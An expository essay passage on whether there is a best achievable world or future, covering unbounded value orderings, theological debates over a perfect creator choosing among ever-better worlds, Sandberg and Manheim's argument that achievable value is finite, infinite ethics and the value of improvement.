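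In the second row, suppose that one world is better than another only if it has at least as much freedom and at least as much joy, and more of one of them. The free world and the joyful world are both better than the world with 3 of each, but neither is better than the other, and they are not equally good. A civilisation in either one has no better world to move to. Common-sense utopia and a universe full of unfamiliar minds could be incomparable in the same way.

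In the third row, world number *n* is worth *n*/(*n* + 1). There is always a better world, but world 99 is worth 0.99, so no later world can be better by more than 0.01. Space travel has a similar limit. Because reachable volume is proportional to the cube of speed, probes at 90% of light speed can reach 73% of the volume that light can. At 99% they can reach 97%, and at 99.9% they can reach 99.7%. No probe can reach 100%, so if using more energy had no downside, there would be no best speed.

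If value has no ceiling, it makes no sense to ask what share of the possible value a world has. Sandberg and Manheim point out that any finite achievement is exactly zero as a fraction of infinite possible value. MacAskill and Moorhouse's scale still works, because its benchmark is the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Suppose the chance of ending up in world *n* is 1/2ⁿ. The chance of going beyond world 13 is about 0.012%, and beyond world 14 about 0.006%, so world 14 is the benchmark. World 13 then scores 13/14, or about 0.93, which makes it near-best even though infinitely many worlds are better than both.

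### Whether a perfect being could choose from an endless series

Philosophers have mostly discussed these orderings in connection with God, since an all-powerful creator has no practical excuse for choosing a worse world. *The Problem of No Best World* (Kraay, 2010) starts from the traditional belief that God is perfect and greater than any other possible being. *God and Possible Worlds* (Kraay, Chantler and Lougheed) sorts the literature by whether there is one best possible world, several or none.

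Leibniz held that we live in the best possible world. He thought that doing less good than one can shows a lack of wisdom or goodness, so a perfect God must have created the best. He also argued that if every world had a better one, God would have had no sufficient reason to choose any of them and would have created nothing. Adams (1972), in *Must God Create the Best?*, replies that creating nothing wouldn't help, since an empty world is itself worse than some of the worlds God could have made.

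Adams also argues that God need not create the best world even if there is one. He imagines a world whose inhabitants would not have existed in the best world. All their lives are worth living, and each is at least as happy as in any other world. God wrongs none of them by creating this world, and nobody can wrong people who never exist. God might choose these creatures out of grace, a love that doesn't depend on how deserving they are. Adams claims only that this fits Jewish and Christian ethics, and he accepts that anyone who judges actions purely by their results will disagree.

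Adams's argument implies that a society of ordinary people doesn't wrong the greater minds it never creates, but such a society may still produce much less value than it could. He discusses a case that makes this shortfall harder to dismiss. A couple who want to raise a child with a severe intellectual disability take a drug that causes the disability, and then give the child a loving and mostly happy life. Most people feel that the couple did something wrong, even if the child has nothing to complain about.

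Aquinas thought that God could always create a better world. One simple reason to agree is that any world could have one more good creature. This works only if extra good creatures always add value, which some views in population ethics deny. Rowe (2002), in *Can God be Free?*, argues that if Aquinas is right, no perfect being created the world. His Principle B is that if an all-knowing being creates a world when it could have created a better one, then a morally better being is possible. But no being could be morally better than a perfect being.

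Norman Kretzmann replied that if there is no best world, God cannot create one, and so is not at fault for failing to. Rowe agrees, but says that for any world God creates, he could have created a better one.

*How an Unsurpassable Being Can Create a Surpassable World* (Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder, 1994) answers arguments like Rowe's with a story about three all-powerful creators. Jove first rules out unacceptable worlds, such as those in which some lives aren't worth living. He numbers the rest from 1 upwards in order of goodness and builds a machine to choose one at random, and it picks world 777. Juno's identical machine picks world 999, which makes her luckier than Jove but no better. Thor chooses world 888 himself. If he chose it because it is better than 777, the same reasoning should have led him to 889, then 890, and so on without end, and he would never have created anything.

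Rowe replied that Thor's standards might be higher, so that he would not settle for less than world 888. In *The Real Problem of No Best World*, Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder (1996) ask what reason Thor could have for drawing the line there. If there are only finitely many good principles for ruling out worlds, Jove can use the strictest of them, and they see no reason to think there are infinitely many. Rowe answered in 2002 that Jove and Thor can follow the same principle, with each rejecting any world he considers unacceptable as long as a better one is available. Jove would accept world 1, while Thor, in this version, accepts nothing below world 801.

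Jove's machine can't give infinitely many worlds equal chances, because the chances have to add up to 1. Suppose it picks world *n* with probability 1/2ⁿ, which makes the average result world 2. A machine that adds 1,000 to every result would be better, and one that adds a million would be better still, so there may be no best machine either. Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder recognise this, and say that Jove could just as well have picked a world arbitrarily. Thor's higher standard amounts to using a better machine, and another creator could always build a better one than Thor's.

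Both sides can agree that every choice from an endless series could have been better, but they disagree about whether this is a moral failing when nobody could avoid it. *God and Infinite Hierarchies of Creatable Worlds* (2006) finds an important ambiguity in Rowe's phrase "do something less good". The phrase could refer to the creator's act or to the resulting world, and Jove and Juno do equally well in the first sense but not in the second. *Atheistic Arguments From Improvability* adds that no true moral principle can demand the impossible. We could therefore know that Principle B is true only if we already knew that perfect beings are impossible, which is what Rowe is trying to prove.

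The same work derives a contradiction about rationality. Suppose Thor considers worlds one at a time and can either create each one or move on. He should move on if he would later create a better world, but create the current one if he would otherwise create nothing. He faces the same choice at every world. If he always moves on, he creates nothing and should have stopped. If he would stop at the next world, he should not stop at this one. A being who always does what reason requires is then both permitted and forbidden to create each world. At least one of the assumptions must be false, most likely one of the rules about when to stop.

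### The wine that always improves

John Pollock, another philosopher, illustrated the problem in 1983 with EverBetter Wine, which improves forever, and asked when we should drink it (quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem*, 2013). If the wine gives *t* units of pleasure when drunk on day *t*, waiting another day always adds a unit, so someone who waits whenever waiting is better never opens the bottle and gets nothing.

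In a similar puzzle, a man in Purgatory can spend tomorrow in Hell in exchange for two later days in Heaven, and he gets the same offer after every day in Hell. Each exchange looks worth making, but if he accepts them all, he stays in Hell forever. Committing to a plan beforehand would save both him and the wine's owner. If the owner commits to day 1,000, they get 1,000 units. The date is arbitrary, since day 1,001 would have been better, but choosing any date is better than waiting forever.

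A small risk can create a best day. If the bottle has a probability *h* of breaking each day, the expected pleasure from planning to drink it on day *t* is

t × (1 − h)ᵗ

With a 1% daily risk, the expected pleasure is highest on days 99 and 100, at about 36.6 units. But if the pleasure doubled every day, the expected pleasure would grow by 98% a day despite the risk, so there would again be no best day.

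A civilisation that put off living well until it knew the best way to live would be making the same mistake. It doesn't have to save everything for one moment, because people can live well in every century. All those lives count, even if later generations live better.

The usual advice is to settle for something good enough, which economists call satisficing. Someone who has found a comfortable pair of shoes can reasonably stop shopping, even if a friend expects the next shop to have better ones. *We Are Optimizers* points out that stopping may be the best use of limited time. A genuine satisficer would stop even if the time had no other use, and the paper questions whether the standard arguments justify this.

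How good the advice is depends on how the worlds are ranked. If there is a best world and it is no harder to reach than a worse one, it is hard to see why anyone should choose the worse one. If there is a limit to how good a world can be, a civilisation can stop at 99% of that limit and know that it is giving up at most 1%.

If there is no limit to how good achievable worlds can be, we have to satisfice, or settle for a world that is good enough, but that doesn't tell us where to stop. We can insist, for instance, that nobody's life is bad, because our reason for that standard doesn't depend on how many better worlds there are. Infinitely many worlds may still meet it. Suppose we number the worlds from worse to better. If people could have world 2,000 as easily as world 1,000, the fact that world 1,000 is good enough is no reason to choose it.

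### Why achievable value may be finite

The endless series may not exist. Sandberg and Manheim argue that, if our present understanding of physics is roughly right, only a finite amount of value is within our reach:

1. We can reach only a finite amount of space, matter and energy, and only a finite time remains before nothing we do now can make a difference.
2. A finite region with finite energy can store only a finite amount of information. For the reachable universe, they put the limit at about 8.3 × 10¹²¹ bits.
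3. With *N* bits there are at most 2ᴺ distinguishable states, so the reachable universe has only finitely many.
4. Values matter to decisions only through comparisons between states. If there are finitely many states, the best is only finitely many steps above the worst.

Their argument is about states, but it extends to whole histories because a finite amount of energy allows only finitely many changes in a finite time. With 10 possible states and 3 moments, there are 10³ = 1,000 possible histories. The actual numbers of states and moments are vastly larger but still finite.

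It follows that some history is maximal. Suppose you start with any achievable history and keep switching to a better one. As long as "better than" never goes round in a circle, you can't return to a history you have left, so you must eventually run out of histories to switch to, and the one you stop at is maximal. This doesn't prove that any history is best, since the example of freedom and joy had only three worlds and still lacked a best one. Sandberg and Manheim doubt that any values are truly incomparable, but they say that value would be finite even if some were.

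Only finitely many new goods can be invented in the time available, so invention wouldn't make the list endless. The same atoms can be part of several valuable things at once, which makes the number of possible goods larger but still finite.

The question is harder if physical quantities are continuous, because there might then be infinitely many slightly different worlds. For example, there are infinitely many temperatures between one degree and the next. Sandberg and Manheim answer that people could still store only a finite amount of information, because noise hides the smallest differences. Their answer works if worlds can differ in value only when someone could notice the difference. If value also depends on exact quantities that nobody could measure, there might still be a ceiling on value that no world reaches.

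The argument also allows that a civilisation could improve for as long as it lasts without coming anywhere near the top of a finite list.

### Giving finite numbers to "infinitely better" goods

Some people think some goods are infinitely better than others, so that no number of bananas could make up for one human life. Philosophers call such preferences lexicographic because they work like alphabetical order, in which "azure" comes before "baa" regardless of the letters after the first. If a single life had infinite value, value would have no limit even in a finite universe.

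Sandberg and Manheim reply that finite numbers can represent these preferences when each good exists only in limited amounts. Suppose there are three goods, A, B and C. One A is better than any amount of B and C, and one B is better than any amount of C. There can be at most M of each. In their preprint of January 2021, a world containing N_A, N_B and N_C of them has the value

U = N_C + N_B(M + 1) + N_A(M² + 1)

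The weight for A is too small. If M is 2, the weights for C, B and A are 1, 3 and 5. Two Bs and two Cs score 2 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 8, while one A scores only 5, so the formula puts the worlds in the wrong order. The same thing happens for every M of 1 or more. The most that B and C can add up to is

M + M(M + 1) = M² + 2M = (M + 1)² − 1

A weight of (M + 1)² for A is therefore just large enough. When M is 2, one A scores 9, which is more than the 8. Decimal numbers work the same way. When M is 9, the weights are 1, 10 and 100, and one hundred is more than nine tens and nine units. For *k* goods the weights go up to (M + 1)ᵏ⁻¹, which is still finite, so the mistake doesn't affect their conclusion.

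They give the example of a galaxy that contains only blueberries, bananas and happy human lives. Even if no number of blueberries is worth a banana and no number of bananas is worth a life, a life never needs to be worth as much as a googol (10¹⁰⁰) blueberries. The corrected weights give the same result. The galaxy's mass would make fewer than 10⁴⁶ blueberries, so a life never needs to be worth more than about 10⁹² of them.

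Gambles are harder to represent with finite weights. With the corrected weights for M = 2, a 50% chance of one A is worth 4.5, less than the certainty of two Bs and two Cs. Someone who thinks A is infinitely better would prefer even the smallest chance of A to that certainty. If we could ignore any chance below one in a thousand, a weight just above 8,000 for A would be enough to represent this preference. If chances can be arbitrarily small, no finite weight is enough.

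Sandberg and Manheim argue that there is a smallest chance worth considering. They imagine a man who gives up a guaranteed dollar for a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of $100 billion. If he then saw the money in his bank account, an error or a delusion would be far more likely than a payment. Perhaps no evidence he could get would convince him the payment was real. They think it absurd to choose something you could never believe had happened, so they ignore any outcome so unlikely that all the possible evidence in the universe couldn't convince you of it.

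This seems right for Robert, but less so for people who care about what happens after their death. A parent can reasonably want their children to be happy in fifty years, even though the parent will never see evidence of it. Someone else might see that evidence, but it isn't obvious that an outcome matters only if somebody could confirm it.

### If physics allows infinities after all

Sandberg and Manheim admit that they can't rule out new physics that would give people infinite energy, time or computation. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader put the chance that we are wrong to think these are finite above 0.1%, which is too high to dismiss. Any positive chance of infinite value has infinite expected value.

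They reply that scientific revolutions have usually added to older theories rather than overturned them, and have often made the limits stricter. For example, relativity rules out speeds that Newton's physics allowed. This pattern may lower the probability of infinite value, but it doesn't affect the objection unless the probability falls to zero.

Their other replies question whether we should maximise expected value in such a case. Nobody can repeat the gamble on which laws of physics are true, so one argument for maximising expected value, that gains and losses even out over many similar gambles, doesn't apply. They also mention treating moral theories like parties that bargain in a parliament, so that a theory with infinite stakes can't decide everything. But they concede in their conclusion that any chance of being wrong leads to something like Pascal's wager, in which the prospect of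 an infinite reward outweighs every ordinary concern.

Avoiding the wager also has drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call fanatical theories reckless and argue that they are "infinity-obsessed", because they rank any chance of an infinite payoff above every certain finite one. The alternative is timidity, which sometimes permits passing up enormous gains to avoid a tiny extra risk. The view that physics allows only finite payoffs reduces the problem only for someone who is completely certain of it.

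### Comparing options in an infinite universe

There may also be infinite value that we can't reach. In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022) note that an influential but disputed theory of the early universe implies that space contains infinitely many near-perfect copies of everything here. If so, the total value of the universe might be infinite whatever we do, and saving a million lives wouldn't increase it.

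Sandberg and Manheim answer that a decision should depend on the difference it makes, and that this difference is finite. Tarsney and Wilkinson make the idea precise with a rule they call Sum of Differences. It compares two outcomes by subtracting the value at each place in one from the value at the same place in the other, then adding up the differences. A "place" can be a person or a position in space and time.

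| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Every later place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Outcome B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A minus B | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both outcomes have infinite total value, but the differences add up to 1, so A is better. Most theories that extend ordinary addition to infinite worlds agree with this rule. The rule gives no answer when the total depends on the order in which the differences are added. If the differences are 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, adding them in pairs gives 0, while taking two gains for every loss gives a total that grows forever.

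A similar rule handles uncertainty by comparing the chances of each value at each place. If two options offer the same chances everywhere except at three places, we can compare their expected values at those three and ignore the rest. Tarsney and Wilkinson conclude that someone who can predictably affect only a finite part of an infinite universe can reason as if nothing else existed. They accept that every theory of infinite value has some implausible consequences, but they don't think these are bad enough to give up on such theories.

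Our choices might also have infinite effects if infinitely many copies of us reason as we do, since on some theories of rational choice, deciding what we do also decides what they do. Sandberg and Manheim accept that in some cosmologies this would make infinite value possible. They find it slightly perverse to base ethics on these theories of choice, whose supporters mostly defend them by saying they lead to better results. Tarsney and Wilkinson add that any infinite effects we could predict would almost certainly be in the far future, which would make the far future matter even more.

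Even when we can compare options, there may be no best one. If option *n* adds one happy person at each of the first *n* places, then under Sum of Differences each option is worse than the next. The series would end only if there were a limit on what we can affect.

### Finite outcomes with infinite expected value

Expected value can be infinite even if every possible outcome is finite. In the St Petersburg game, someone flips a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The chance of each prize halves as the prize doubles, so each adds $1 to the expected value:

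½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + ... = 1 + 1 + 1 + ...

The game's expected value is infinite, although every possible prize is finite. A known limit on the prizes makes the expected value finite too. If the game pays nothing after 100 tails in a row, for example, its expected value is exactly $100. Sandberg and Manheim's argument provides such a limit for the value of the future, as long as we know which theory of physics is true.

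If we don't, the problem returns. Suppose there are infinitely many possible theories of physics, where theory *n* has probability 1/2ⁿ and limits achievable value to 2ⁿ. Achievable value is finite on every theory, but the expected limit is infinite. Tarsney and Wilkinson suggest that unbounded finite effects like these may be a greater challenge than infinite value.

The expected value of the future might be undefined rather than infinite. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson argues that our evidence plausibly supports probabilities like those in the Pasadena game, in which gains and losses alternate. Their contributions to the expected value are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. Added in that order, they sum to about 0.69, but in another order they can sum to any number. If the value of the future is like this, then under plain expected-value reasoning no option is ever better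 than any other. Some options clearly are better than others, so we have good reason to look for a better rule.

### Whether improvement is part of the good

Perhaps a civilisation shouldn't aim for any final state. The technology writer Kevin Kelly uses the word *protopia* for a society that gets slightly better every year without becoming perfect. Small steps are easier to test and reverse than a grand plan, and people who disagree about the ideal society can often agree on the next improvement. Protopia also requires less of people than viatopia, because nobody has to think about how to reach a near-best future.

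A series of small improvements can also stop short of the best achievable world. Suppose four possible societies are arranged in a row, worth 3, 5, 4 and 9, and people can move only to a neighbouring one. If they start at 3 and accept only improvements, they will move to 5 and stop there, with little more than half the value they could have had, because they would have to pass through 4 to reach 9.

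If there is a best possible level of value, a society that starts at 1% of it and grows by 1% a year reaches it after about 463 years. The society could improve for longer if its gains shrank, for example if it closed half the remaining gap every century, but then most of the gains would come early.

Novelty might also run out, which would be a problem for Fun Theory. A mind with three bits of memory has only eight possible states, so it must repeat one by the ninth moment. An immortal mind of any fixed size would also have to repeat itself eventually.

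Nobody in our universe is likely to live that long. If the connections in a human brain hold 100 terabytes, they have about 2 to the power of 8 × 10¹⁴ possible states, a number with 240 trillion digits. The energy in a supercluster of galaxies might be enough to erase about 10⁹³ bits. Even if each erasure allowed an entirely new thought, there would be only 10⁹³ thoughts, a number with 94 digits, which is far fewer than the brain's possible states.

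Valuable novelty could run out much sooner. Most possible brain states are probably noise, and changing one letter in a novel doesn't produce a new masterpiece. Suppose people make the best discoveries first, and the *n*th is worth 1/*n*² as much as the first. All the discoveries together are then worth about 1.64 times the first, and the first ten provide 94% of that. If the *n*th is worth 1/*n* as much instead, the first ten are worth 2.9 times the first, the first million are worth 14.4 times, and the total grows without limit. A civilisation could keep finding new things in both cases, but in the first case it would soon gain little by doing so.

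Improvement might also matter for its own sake. Suppose the five centuries of one history are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, or 15 in total, while those of another are worth 5 each, or 25 in total. If we only add up the value, the second history is better.

Someone who values improvement might add a bonus *b* for each century that is better than the one before. The rising history then scores 15 + 4*b* and the level one still scores 25, so the rising history scores higher only if *b* is more than 2.5, which is half the value of a century at the top. That seems like a lot of weight to give improvement, especially if the people in the first century aren't the ones who enjoy the last. If people enjoy progress, that enjoyment should already be part of each century's value, and adding a bonus would count it twice.

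But a civilisation that values improvement doesn't have to start so low. If its centuries are worth 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 4.9 and 5, the total is 24 and it gets the same four bonuses, so it beats the level history whenever *b* is more than 0.25. With steps of size *s*, the score is

25 − 10s + 4b

Smaller steps give a higher score, but when *s* is zero there is no improvement and the bonus disappears. So unless there is a smallest step that counts as an improvement, scores can approach 25 + 4*b* but never reach it, and no history is best. If the bonus depended on the size of each step instead, a large enough bonus would favour making the first century as bad as possible so that later ones could improve more, and it is hard to believe anyone should want that.
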